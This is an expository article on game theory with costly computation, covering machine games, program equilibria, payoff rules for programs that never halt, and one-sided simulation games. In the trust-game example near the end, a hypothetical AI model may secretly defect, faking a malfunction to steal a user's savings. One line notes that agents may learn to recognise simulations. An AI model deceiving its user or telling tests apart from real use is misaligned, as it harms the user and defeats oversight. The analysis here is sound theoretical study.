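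The player has to choose the machine before seeing the number. Otherwise the best choice for a prime number would be a machine that outputs "prime" without any test. Abstaining can therefore be the best policy overall even though, for every number, some machine gives the right answer immediately. In ordinary games, by contrast, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each type that can occur.

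### Costly randomisation can remove every equilibrium

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players can randomise. Machine games may have no equilibrium, because the computation needed to randomise may reduce a player's payoff.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. In the only equilibrium of the ordinary game, both players choose each move with probability one third. Suppose that a player is charged ε > 0 for using a machine that randomises, and nothing for using one that always plays the same move.

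Then no pair of machines is an equilibrium. If a player's machine randomises, its payoff before costs is an average of what its moves earn against the opponent. At least one of those moves earns at least the average, so the player can always play that move and save ε. So neither machine can randomise in an equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one player is not winning, and that player can switch to the move that beats the opponent's.

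The problem can arise even without a charge for randomness. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps are free and later steps cost something. A machine that tosses fair coins cannot produce probabilities of exactly one third in a fixed number of tosses, because T tosses give only multiples of 1/2^T. It can toss twice, assign one move to each of three results and start again on the fourth, but whatever the limit, it will sometimes exceed it. A player who ever pays for extra steps would do better with a fixed move, which is free. If neither player ever pays, neither chooses the three moves exactly equally often, so each could earn more than zero with the right fixed move. Their payoffs add up to zero, so they cannot both already be earning that much, and at least one would gain by switching.

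However, the players can come extremely close to an equilibrium. If each machine is set to give up and play rock after 10,000 tosses, the probability that it gives up is only (1/4)^5,000. A player would gain almost nothing by switching to another machine.

### Conditions that bring equilibrium back

An equilibrium exists if randomising between machines is free. More exactly, Halpern and Pass show that the following conditions are enough:

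- The players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, or from machines that pick one of these at random and run it.
- There are finitely many types.
- A computer can calculate the probabilities and utilities to any desired accuracy.
- Picking a machine at random costs nothing beyond the cost of running the machine picked.

The deterministic machines can still differ in cost, so these conditions allow charges for time and memory.

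The proof begins by treating each deterministic machine as an action. The payoff from a combination of machines is its expected utility, including all computation costs. This is an ordinary finite game, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium in which players may choose their machines at random.

But a Turing machine may be unable to generate those probabilities, because most real numbers are not computable. The equilibrium conditions can be written as a list of polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients. A theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg implies that if such a list has a real solution, it also has a computable one. Some equilibrium therefore uses only computable probabilities.

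Finally, to make the random choice, a machine divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths are the required probabilities, one for each deterministic machine. It tosses a coin to generate the binary digits of a random number until they determine which piece the number falls in, then runs the corresponding machine. This ends after finitely many tosses with probability 1. In rock-paper-scissors, each of the three pieces has length one third.

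Free randomisation is a strong assumption if players really toss coins, as the example with 10,000 free steps shows. It is easier to accept if the probabilities describe what opponents believe about a player's choice of machine, because each player then picks one deterministic machine without randomising.

### When full disclosure costs too much

The revelation principle is a standard result about games with a mediator, who collects messages from the players and advises them. For any equilibrium of such a game, another mediator can produce the same result in an equilibrium where all players truthfully report all their private information and then follow the advice. This simplifies the design of auctions and other institutions, because economists need to consider only mechanisms with such an equilibrium.

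The principle fails when communication or computation is costly. Suppose two players each hold a number with 1,000 binary digits. Either the numbers are identical or they agree in at most 9 places. Each player earns 1 if they correctly state which is the case and have sent at most 10 digits, and 0 otherwise.

A mediator can ask both players for their first 10 digits and tell them whether the digits match. If the numbers differ, they agree in at most 9 places, so at least one of the first 10 digits must differ. Both players can therefore earn 1 in equilibrium. But no mediator can make it worthwhile to report the whole number, because a player who sends all 1,000 digits earns 0.

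### Tit for tat when memory is costly

A cost of computation can also support cooperation. Consider again a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts for a known number of rounds, N. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

A payoff in round m is multiplied by δ^m, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. This discount applies to later rounds of the game, not to steps of computation. In each round, a machine receives the opponent's previous action as input. A machine that plays tit for tat only has to copy this input, so it needs no memory. In Rubinstein's model, the same strategy needs a second state because an automaton has to store the opponent's last action in its state.

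Suppose that any machine with memory costs at least α, and that the opponent plays tit for tat. Ignoring costs, the best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. Defecting gains 5 − 3 = 2 in round N, which is worth 2δ^N. But the machine must track the round number, which takes memory. If α is at least 2δ^N, the gain does not exceed the cost.

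With δ = 0.9 and N = 50, defecting in the last round gains 2δ^N, or about 0.01, so a very small charge for memory is enough to deter it. With only 10 rounds, the charge would have to be about 0.7. The required charge shrinks in longer games because the last round counts for less. Without discounting, defecting in the last round would gain 2, so the charge would have to be at least 2 however long the game was.

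A player also does no better by defecting earlier. Defecting in round k gains the player 2δ^k, but the opponent defects in the next round, and the player then loses at least 6δ^(k+1), which is 5.4δ^k when δ = 0.9.

This leaves memoryless machines that sometimes defect at random. Such a machine cannot distinguish the last round from earlier rounds in which the opponent has just cooperated. If N is greater than 2, it is at least as likely to start defecting too early as to start in the last round. Starting in round N − 1 loses at least 6δ^N − 2δ^(N−1), which is more than the 2δ^N gained by starting in round N whenever δ is above 0.5. Using such a machine therefore loses on average, so tit for tat is a best reply to itself, and both players cooperate in every round.

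Halpern and Pass present this as a simpler explanation of cooperation than Neyman's, which needs large automata and complicated strategies. But the result depends on what the players are charged for. In this game, a charge for remembering the round number preserves cooperation, while Rubinstein's charge for unused states eliminates it.

### Letting the machines read each other

In the basic machine game, the machines do not read each other's code. Each receives only its own player's type and some random bits, and its output and complexity don't depend on which machines the other players chose. A type cannot supply the opponent's code, because chance draws the types from a fixed distribution regardless of the machines chosen. Halpern and Pass also consider machines that exchange messages through a mediator, but a machine could send a false description of itself.

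A machine game becomes a program game with costly computation when each machine receives the other's text as input and its complexity includes the work it does on that text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's action is then M₁(M₂), and the complexity of M₁ is C₁(M₁, M₂). *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) combines programs that read each other with a discount for each step of computation, and proves a folk theorem for the resulting game.

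When inspection has a cost, the method of inspection matters. Suppose both players in the one-shot game, which pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, submit the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If the program is 10,000 characters long and comparing each character costs 0.00001, checking costs 0.1 and each player ends up with 2.9. A player who switches to any other program still earns at most 1, so the pair remains an equilibrium as long as the check costs no more than 2.

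Reading each other's code also removes the problem Rubinstein found. In his game, a player can drop an unused threat because the opponent sees only actions. In the program game, a player who deletes the comparison to save 0.1 changes the program's text, and the opponent's program defects in response.

If a model subtracts from a program's payoff for each step it simulates, the total subtracted depends on how the opponent wrote their program. A simpler model subtracts a fixed amount for each run of the opponent's program, however long the run takes.

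### Whether a cost can explain anything at all

One objection to machine games is that a suitable cost function can make any computable behaviour rational. Suppose that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, every machine except the one that always cooperates costs 2. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 4 − 2 = 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1 − 2 = −1. Cooperation is now the best choice whatever the other player does, but only because the modeller chose these costs.

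Halpern and Pass reply that people keep using strategies they know to be imperfect because switching takes effort. This is a good reason to allow such costs, but it does not justify any particular one. Explaining behaviour by a cost is convincing only if there is evidence for the cost apart from that behaviour.

Researchers can test some costs this way. If people cooperate in the repeated game because keeping track of the rounds is hard, showing them how many rounds remain should change how they play. Competitive swimmers use lap counters, which suggests that keeping count takes effort. For programs, researchers can measure running time and memory, and can set a cost per step before they look at how the programs play. The effort of finding or changing a strategy is harder to measure, so explanations that rely on it deserve more suspicion.

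### Who pays for choosing the machine

A more serious objection is that players are charged for running a machine but not for working out which one is best. Rubinstein says his model leaves out this second cost. The omission is large because players have so many strategies to choose from. Neyman points out that in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 100 rounds, just writing down the number of possible strategies would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

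The players must also know how long every available machine takes on every relevant input. The halting theorem shows that no general method can determine even which machines finish. In the primality game, a player might save time by abstaining, but must first work out that every adequate test takes too long to be worth running, and is not charged for that reasoning.

The assumption is reasonable when players have long experience with a small set of machines. For less familiar machines, Halpern and colleagues let players be uncertain about running times and outputs. A player might believe, for instance, that a machine has a two-thirds chance of finishing within 2²⁰ steps. Their model also allows for mathematically impossible situations, such as a composite number being prime, because a player who has not done the calculation may consider them possible. But working out sensible probabilities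 also takes computation, and Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their framework does not charge for it.

They could add this charge, but would then have to define the best decision for a player who has not yet worked out the probabilities or utilities. One proposal is to start each player with a few machines they understand, including one that searches for others. The player can stop searching at any time and use the best machine found so far. Halpern and Pass also study players who can switch machines during a computation, for example when they have already learned enough to stop. Switching lets players correct a poor initial choice, but they still have to judge whether it is worthwhile.

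A different response is to judge the result without asking how the player found it. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II" rationality for this in 1971. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* explains that an agent is rational in this sense if no other combination of deliberation and action open to it would have given it higher utility. This fits program games fairly well, because a programmer can spend months on a program that must act within a second, and the rules limit the program's computation but not the programmer's work. But the definition gives the programmer no method for finding the best program.

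Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not assume that an agent already knows the results of all relevant calculations. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses that predict certain rewards for certain choices. It repeatedly tests every hypothesis it can compute efficiently, and follows those that predict high rewards and turn out to be right. It can therefore learn which methods work without calculating this in advance. They also prove a folk theorem about the strategies that such agents can settle on when they play each other. Because the approach depends on repetition, it is of little use to a player who submits one program for a single game.

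## Deciding what happens when a program does not finish

When payoffs are discounted for computation time, a player with a slower program gets a lower payoff, but a program in a general-purpose language may also run forever. The rules must then assign payoffs to both players. Otherwise, some pairs of programs have no payoffs, and nobody can determine which pairs are equilibria.

A good rule gives players no reason to submit a program that never finishes or one that makes the opponent's program run forever.

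### Admitting only programs that finish

Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a very simple programming language. Its programs can store values, compare texts, branch on the result and name an action. The language has no loops and no instruction for running another program, so every program stops. An organiser can check that a program is valid just by confirming that every branch ends in an action.

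A player who submits an invalid program gets a very low payoff, and the other players get very high ones. These high payoffs don't encourage sabotage, because a program's validity depends only on its own text, which opponents cannot change. If the same rule covered programs that run forever, players would have a strong reason to write programs that keep their opponents' programs from finishing.

Tennenholtz also allows richer languages, as long as every program eventually chooses an action no matter which programs it faces. The halting theorem implies that no method can check this for every program in a general-purpose language.

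Duclaux and colleagues require only that the admitted programs halt against each other, so whether a program is admissible can depend on the rest of the set. Suppose a program cooperates with an exact copy of itself, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its action. Two players write this program, but one adds a comment. Each version halts against itself and against any program that always plays the same action, but the two versions simulate each other endlessly. An organiser can admit either version but not both, and neither player can tell from their own program alone whether it is admissible.

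Both restrictions rule out stalling and trapping completely. The drawback of Tennenholtz's restriction is that programs can't run their opponents. The folk theorem in that model doesn't need simulation, because programs can detect a deviation by comparing texts, but some other equilibria do need simulation.

### Leaving the payoff undefined

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study programs that simulate their opponents, so the programming language must allow simulation. They leave the payoffs undefined when the programs don't halt against each other. To decide whether a program is a best response, they compare it only with programs that halt against the opponent's program.

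By itself, this convention would allow absurd equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program, defects if it cooperates, and loops forever if it defects. Suppose also that player 2 submits the program that always cooperates. Then player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 0.

Player 2 would like to defect, but then player 1's program would loop, so the definition doesn't count defecting as an alternative. Player 2's remaining programs all cooperate and earn 0. The pair therefore counts as an equilibrium, although player 2 gets less than the minimax payoff of 1.

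Cooper and colleagues add a condition for simulating programs in general that excludes such threats. The programs must still halt against each other if a player replaces one of them with any program that halts on the same inputs. The pair in the example violates this condition, because always-cooperate and always-defect both halt on every input, but swapping one for the other makes player 1's program loop. Under this condition, a player can always switch to a program that secures their minimax payoff, so no equilibrium gives them less.

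### Giving an unfinished program a payoff

The rules can also admit every program and assign a payoff to each possible result. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) suggests treating a program that never halts as if it had played a default action, such as defecting. Fortnow gives a player zero if their program never halts. If the other player's program does halt, that player gets the highest payoff their action could have earned against any action of the opponent, discounted for their own computation time.

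Fortnow notes that the results also hold if the player whose program halts gets the lowest such payoff instead of the highest. The table shows the payoffs under each rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma when player 2's program never halts, ignoring the discount. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| Rule | Player 1 cooperates | Player 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nonhalting counts as defecting | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
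| Fortnow's rule (highest payoff) | 3, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Fortnow's variant (lowest payoff) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

If nonhalting counts as defecting, a player who stalls gets the same payoff as one who defects openly. Under Fortnow's rule and its variant, a player who stalls gets zero and could never do worse by finishing.

This holds only if no payoff is negative. Fortnow and Santhanam, who use the same rule for nonhalting programs, also exclude negative payoffs. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 3.5 lower, mutual cooperation would give each player −0.5, and a player could get zero by looping forever. In Fortnow's chess example, a loss gives 1 point, so that losing is better than playing on indefinitely.

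Trapping is a more serious problem for Fortnow's rule. Suppose player 2's program tests its opponents for honesty. It runs player 1's program first against one that always cooperates and then against itself, and cooperates only if player 1's program cooperated both times. Player 1 can get a payoff of 3 by always cooperating.

But player 1 can do better with a program that loops for ever when it reads the text of the always-cooperate program, and defects at once against anything else. Player 2's program never finishes its first test, so player 2 gets zero and player 1 gets almost 4. If the rules gave player 1 the lowest payoff for defecting, or treated player 2 as a defector, this program would earn only 1. Fortnow prefers the highest payoff because a player shouldn't suffer when someone else's program runs for ever, but that rule also rewards a player who deliberately makes an opponent's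 program run for ever.

When a program that does not halt is assigned a default action, the choice of action matters in the same way. If not halting counted as cooperating, player 1 would again earn 4 from the trap. The default should be an action that no player would want to force on an opponent, and some games may have no such action.

Nobody can apply any of these rules exactly, because no amount of waiting shows that a program will never finish. In practice, organisers set a deadline. For example, AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast episode on program equilibrium, mentions a tournament where slow programs were disqualified.

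Under discounting, a distant deadline hardly affects the slow player, whose payoff is already close to zero, but it can greatly affect the other player. Suppose player 1 cooperates at once and player 2's program would defect after a quadrillion steps. Under Fortnow's rule, player 1 should get 0. If the organiser stops player 2's program before it defects and treats it as nonhalting, player 1 gets 3.

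### Fortnow's two equilibrium programs

In Fortnow's model, players can submit any program in a general-purpose language. Each program receives both texts, its own and the opponent's. If player i's program outputs action aᵢ after tᵢ steps, and both programs finish, player i gets

δ^tᵢ × uᵢ(a₁, a₂),

where uᵢ is the ordinary payoff and both players have the same discount factor δ. An output that isn't a valid action counts as not finishing. The programs must be deterministic, but a player may choose at random which program to submit.

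The equilibrium uses two programs that mirror each other. Player 1's program contains a string r₁ of n random bits, which player 1 draws before submitting it, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether player 2's text is the expected one, apart from player 2's own random string r₂.
2. If so, it combines r₁ and r₂, looks up the result in a table of action pairs, and plays its own half of the pair.
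3. If not, it runs player 2's program on the two actual texts. If that run outputs an action, it plays the reply that gives player 2 the lowest payoff.

To sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every entry in the table is "both cooperate", and the strings make no difference.

The strings are useful when the players want to coordinate random choices. Suppose each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. If both could watch the same coin toss, they could choose A on heads and B on tails, and each would get 1.5 on average. If they randomise independently and their average payoffs are equal, each gets at most 0.75 on average.

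Fortnow's programs produce a shared coin toss from two private ones. They combine the strings by the operation XOR, which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. In this game, one bit each is enough:

| Player 1's bit | Player 2's bit | XOR | Both programs play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A |

Player 2 prefers B, but cannot make it more likely by choosing a particular bit. If player 2 always submits 1, the result is B when player 1's bit is 0 and A when it is 1, so each still has probability one half. Likewise, the XOR of two longer strings is uniformly random as long as one player's string is. This works only if neither player sees the other's program before submitting their own.

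With n bits, the table has 2^n entries, and the players can give each pair of actions any probability that is a multiple of 1/2^n. Ten bits allow steps of about a tenth of a percentage point. Fortnow adapted the technique from Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, who used it in a more general model of commitments. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only independent randomisation.

### The folk theorem and its punishment level

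Fortnow's folk theorem applies to two-player games with finitely many actions and no negative payoffs. It covers any probability distribution over pairs of actions that gives each player at least a certain punishment level, as long as each player's highest payoff in the game is above that level. For every ε > 0, there is a discount factor δ below one for which some equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff within ε of the distribution's.

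The punishment level is the pure minimax payoff, which is the minimax payoff when the punisher cannot randomise:

- for player 1, the minimum over a₂ of the maximum over a₁ of u₁(a₁, a₂)
- for player 2, the minimum over a₁ of the maximum over a₂ of u₂(a₁, a₂).

Fortnow's printed formulas have u₁ and u₂ the wrong way round, but the proof uses them correctly.

The first step of the proof is to adjust the distribution slightly, if necessary, so that each player's expected payoff is above their punishment level. If player 2 then deviates while player 1 keeps the equilibrium program, there are three cases.

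Player 2 gains nothing by keeping the program but choosing r₂ in some other way, because the XOR remains uniformly random and the program takes just as long to run.

If player 2 submits a different program that never halts, player 2 gets zero.

If player 2 submits a different program that halts with action a₂, player 1's program finds a₂ by simulation and plays the reply that is worst for player 2. Player 2 then gets at most the pure minimax payoff, which is less than the equilibrium payoff if δ is close enough to one. The simulation can't run forever here, because it uses exactly the texts that player 2's program receives in the real run, so it halts if the real run does.

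This punishment often leaves the deviator with less than the pure minimax payoff, because the punisher already knows the deviator's action. By deviating, player 2 can get at most the maximum over a₂ of the minimum over a₁ of u₂(a₁, a₂). This is never more than the pure minimax payoff, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both are 1.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 2 wins 1 if the coins match, and player 1 wins 1 if they don't. The most player 2 can get depends on how player 1 chooses. If player 1 has to commit to heads or tails first, player 2 can match it and get 1, which is the pure minimax payoff. If player 1 tosses a coin, player 2 gets one half on average. If player 1 sees player 2's choice before moving, player 2 gets 0.

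Fortnow's punisher is in this last position. Player 2 can toss a coin to decide which program to submit, but player 1's program then reads the program that player 2 chose, so the proof's method can sustain an equilibrium in which player 2 wins only 10% of the time. In Tennenholtz's model, a program can output "heads with probability one half". Reading it does not reveal which side it will play, so player 2 can always secure a one-half chance of winning.

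The theorem covers only two players, and Fortnow leaves open the question of games with more than two. The equilibria only come close to the chosen payoffs, partly because running the programs takes some time.

### How many steps cooperation can afford

Fortnow suggests a discount factor δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for current technology, which makes the discount after t steps, δ^t, very close to e^(−t/10¹²). In *Discounted Time* (2008), the blog post that introduced the idea, Fortnow notes that the discount is almost linear in t at first and exponential later.

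In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects immediately gets almost exactly 1. If the equilibrium programs take t steps to compare texts and cooperate, each player gets 3δ^t.

| Steps taken | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.999997 |
| 1 billion | 2.997 |
| 100 billion | 2.71 |
| 1 trillion | 1.10 |
| 1.1 trillion | 0.9986 |

Cooperation is better as long as 3δ^t > 1, which requires t to be less than 10¹² × ln 3, or about 1.1 trillion steps. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would take about 18 minutes to run that many. Comparing two texts of 10,000 characters takes a tiny fraction of that time, so the discount has practically no effect on the equilibrium.

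Even a discount this small rules out exhaustive computation. In Fortnow's chess example, a win is worth 100 points and a draw 50. A program that searched the full game tree would end up with less than the 1 point it could get by resigning at once. Perfect play is therefore no longer an equilibrium, assuming there is no fast way to compute it. Fortnow expects players to search a few moves ahead and then estimate their chances, as people and chess programs do, but doubts that anyone could describe the exact equilibrium.

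The time available also depends on how much a player gains from the agreement. In the unequal outcome described earlier, where player 1 expects 1.5 and player 2 expects 3.5, player 1's payoff falls to 1 after about 410 billion steps. If an agreement gave player 1 only 1.01, the limit would be about 10 billion steps, and with no gain it would be zero.

### A game with nothing to gain from reading

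Fortnow uses the following game to show why each player must be able to get more than the punishment level.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 chooses the row and can guarantee a payoff of 1 by playing Up. No outcome gives player 1 more than 1, so the punishment level equals player 1's highest payoff. Fortnow calls this an empty interior.

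Suppose the players want expected payoffs of 1 and 3. They could play Up and Left half the time, and Down and Right the other half. Or player 2 could always play Right while player 1 plays Up with probability 2/3 and Down with probability 1/3. In Tennenholtz's model, where computation is free, these payoffs are possible in equilibrium. Player 1 gets 1 either way and has no reason to deviate.

Discounting gives player 1 a reason not to read player 2's text. A program that plays Up immediately also earns 1, and it loses less to the discount than one that reads the text first. In equilibrium, player 1's program must therefore choose Up or Down immediately.

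Player 2 can then deviate without being punished. Left gives player 2 a higher payoff than Right if player 1 plays Up, and the same payoff if player 1 plays Down. Player 2 can expect about 3 only if player 1 sometimes plays Up, so player 2 switches to Left. Player 1 then has no reason to play Down, which would give player 1 a payoff of 0. No equilibrium comes close to payoffs of 1 and 3, however small the discount is. Like Rubinstein's tiny fee for states, the discount breaks an agreement by making a player drop an ability that lowers the player's payoff but that the agreement depends on.

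### The largest-integer game

Simulation also creates an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. In that game, two players each name a whole number. The player with the larger number gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If the numbers are equal, they get 50 each.

Without programs, this game has no Nash equilibrium, because whatever strategy one player uses, even a random one, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time. Tennenholtz's programs don't help. A program can detect a deviation by comparing texts, but it must respond with a number that its programmer chose in advance, and the deviator can read that number and name a larger one.

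Fortnow's programs output 1 if the texts are as expected. Otherwise, they run the opponent's program and output its number plus one. If both players submit these programs, each gets 50, minus a tiny discount. If one player deviates, that player's program either outputs a number and loses to the other program's higher number, or runs forever. Either way, the deviator earns zero, so neither player gains by deviating.

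This result depends on the programs reading each other's code as well as on the discount. Fortnow and Santhanam analyse the game with discounted time but with programs that can't read each other. They find pairs of programs from which neither player can gain by switching, in the limit as the discounts approach zero. In all such pairs, both players' payoffs approach zero because the players spend so long producing enormous numbers. Reading the opponent's code raises each player's payoff from almost zero to almost 50.

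If player 2's computer is known to be much faster than player 1's, player 2 can win in some equilibria without code reading by naming a number that player 1 would take too long to write.

### Who pays for the punishment

The weak point of Fortnow's construction is that the punisher must simulate the deviator, and this computation lowers the punisher's own payoff. If the deviator loops forever, the punisher does too, and both get zero. Fortnow's rule gives a player the best payoff for their action when the opponent never halts, but this doesn't help the punisher, which never reaches an action.

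A slow deviation is almost as bad. Suppose player 2 submits a program that waits for a trillion steps and then defects, which earns player 2 about 0.37. If each step takes ten steps to simulate, player 1's program needs ten trillion steps and earns about 0.00005. Player 1 could have earned almost 1 by defecting immediately.

As Oesterheld says on AXRP, researchers almost always analyse program games by looking for Nash equilibria. Punishing reduces the punishing program's own payoff only after a deviation, so this loss, however large, doesn't affect whether a pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium.

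In many games, a threat that would hurt the player who carries it out has another problem, which is that the player may prefer not to follow through. This is less of a problem here because a program punishes automatically, whatever its player would prefer by then. The remaining concern is that the opponent may submit an unexpected program by mistake or out of spite.

A small risk of this doesn't destroy the equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the opponent submits something unexpected with probability q, and ignore the small discount on the equilibrium programs. A player who keeps the agreed program gets 3 with probability 1 − q and at least 0 otherwise. Any other program gets at most 1 with probability 1 − q and at most 4 otherwise. Keeping the agreed program is better if

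3(1 − q) > (1 − q) + 4q,

which is true whenever q is less than one third. The margin is much smaller in agreements that give a player only slightly more than the punishment level.

The players could still have agreed on a better program, the exact-copy program, which deters deviation just as well without simulating anything. It does not need to predict what the deviator will do, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma defecting punishes the deviator most, whichever action the deviator takes. If one player accidentally adds a space to the text, two exact-copy programs earn 1 each, while two of Fortnow's would simulate each other forever and earn nothing.

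Simulation is necessary in games where the right punishment depends on the deviator's action, such as matching pennies and the largest-integer game. The punisher still doesn't have to simulate forever, because discounting eventually lowers a slow deviator's payoff enough to punish it anyway. In the largest-integer game, a deviator that takes more than about 0.7 trillion steps gets less than 50 even if it wins the full 100. The punisher can stop the simulation at that point and name any number. This guarantees that the punisher finishes, and it also ends the regress between two programs that differ by a space.

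Even with this limit, a punisher that takes ten steps to simulate each step will have run about seven trillion steps by the time it reaches the limit, and will keep only a thousandth of any payoff. The limit also depends on Fortnow's assumption that both players have the same discount factor. If the deviator's computer is ten times faster, the punisher has to simulate ten times as many steps before the delay alone is enough to deter the deviator.

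## Finding the equilibrium when one player can pay to simulate the other

If simulating the other player subtracts a fixed amount from a player's payoff, the player only has to decide whether to simulate. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this decision in two-player games where only one player can simulate the other, which avoids the regress of mutual simulation.

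### One extra action

The simulation game starts from an ordinary game with finitely many actions and gives player 1, the simulator, one extra action. Player 1 can pay the simulation cost c, learn which action player 2 is going to take, and play the best reply to it. If player 2's action is b, simulating gives player 1

max over a of u₁(a, b) − c.

Player 2, the simulated player, gets the ordinary payoff from b and that reply. Player 2 doesn't know whether player 1 will simulate, and player 2's program can't tell a simulation from the real game.

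The model also assumes that simulations are always accurate. Kovařík and colleagues point out that in practice the other party might supply fake source code or change the program after sharing it. As AI agents become more capable, they may learn to recognise simulations.

Unlike Fortnow's programs, the simulator cannot commit to a reply that rewards or punishes the other player. Simulation is therefore useless in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the simulator would defect whatever the other player did. Simulation can help only in games where the simulator's best reply depends on what the other player does.

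### The trust game

The paper's main example is a game of this kind. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction while Bobble takes $150,000. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

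| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

After simulating, Alice trusts a cooperating assistant and walks out on a defecting one.

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. If there were any chance that she would trust, Bobble would do better by defecting, and she would then do better by walking out. Bobble must also defect at least 20% of the time, because otherwise Alice would do better by trusting. Both get nothing, although both could get 25.

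Now suppose that Bobble shares the source code and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant. If Bobble always cooperates, Alice can save $7,000 by trusting blindly instead of simulating. But if she always trusts blindly, Bobble gains by defecting. So in any equilibrium where Alice sometimes simulates, both players must randomise.

### How much a simulation is worth

The value of information is the amount by which a free simulation would raise the simulator's expected payoff. If player 2 plays each action b with probability q(b), it equals

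V = Σ q(b) × [max over a of u₁(a, b)] − max over a of [Σ q(b) × u₁(a, b)],

where both sums run over player 2's actions. The first term is the simulator's average payoff from knowing the action in advance. The second is the best average payoff without knowing it.

For Alice, the value depends on how often Bobble defects:

| Chance that Bobble defects | Best payoff without simulating | Payoff with a free simulation | Value of information |
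|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 7% | 16.25 | 23.25 | 7 |
| 20% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 72% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The information is worthless if Alice already knows what Bobble will do, and most valuable at 20%, where trusting and walking out are equally good.

A player who simulates gets the best payoff available without simulating, plus the value of the information, V, minus the cost of simulating, c. The player should always simulate if V is greater than c and never if V is less than c. So if the player sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't in equilibrium, the opponent's behaviour must make V equal to c.

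### The equilibrium at a cost of 7

With c = 7, the table leaves two possibilities, that Bobble defects 7% of the time or 72% of the time.

At 72%, Alice's best alternative to simulating is walking out, so she would mix only those two actions. Bobble would then gain nothing by defecting, because Alice would either detect it or walk out anyway. Bobble would therefore always cooperate, which contradicts the 72%.

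At 7%, Alice's best alternative is trusting blindly. Let q be the probability that Bobble defects. She is indifferent between the two actions if

25(1 − q) − 100q = 25(1 − q) − c,

so q = c/100, or 7/100. Trusting blindly costs her 7 on average through theft, and simulating costs her 7 in fees. Her payoff is 23.25 − 7 = 16.25 either way.

Bobble must be indifferent too. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly. Defecting earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If p is the probability that she simulates, the two are equal when

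150(1 − p) = 25,

so Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6. Bobble's payoff is 25.

Both players do much better than the zero they get without simulation. Bobble gets as much as it would if cooperation were certain, and it steals from Alice only when it defects and she trusts blindly, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

The old outcome remains possible, however. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, a simulation is worth at most 7 to Alice, so she can still walk out without simulating. Bobble has no reason to change because it then gets nothing whatever it does. Simulation adds a good equilibrium to the trust game without removing the bad ones, just as reading source code does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

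At other costs, Alice's payoff in the good equilibrium is 25 − 1.25c. Each one-dollar increase in the price lowers her payoff by a dollar when she simulates, plus 25 cents because Bobble cooperates less often. Her payoff reaches zero at c = 20, which is also the most a simulation can be worth to her. Above that price she never simulates, and the only remaining equilibria are those in which she walks out.

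### Why a lower price does not mean more simulation

Alice's payoff depends on the price, but the frequency with which she simulates does not:

| Simulation cost | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 19 | 5/6 | 19% | 1.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | never | at least 20% | 0 | 0 |

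Alice's probabilities have to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation, so its price doesn't affect Alice's probabilities. It does affect Bobble's, because they have to keep Alice indifferent between simulating and trusting, and she pays to simulate. A lower price makes Bobble defect less often, which benefits Alice even though she simulates as often as before.

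How often she simulates depends instead on how much Bobble could get by defecting when she trusts it without simulating. She would simulate half the time if that payoff were only 50, and 97.5% of the time if it were 1,000.

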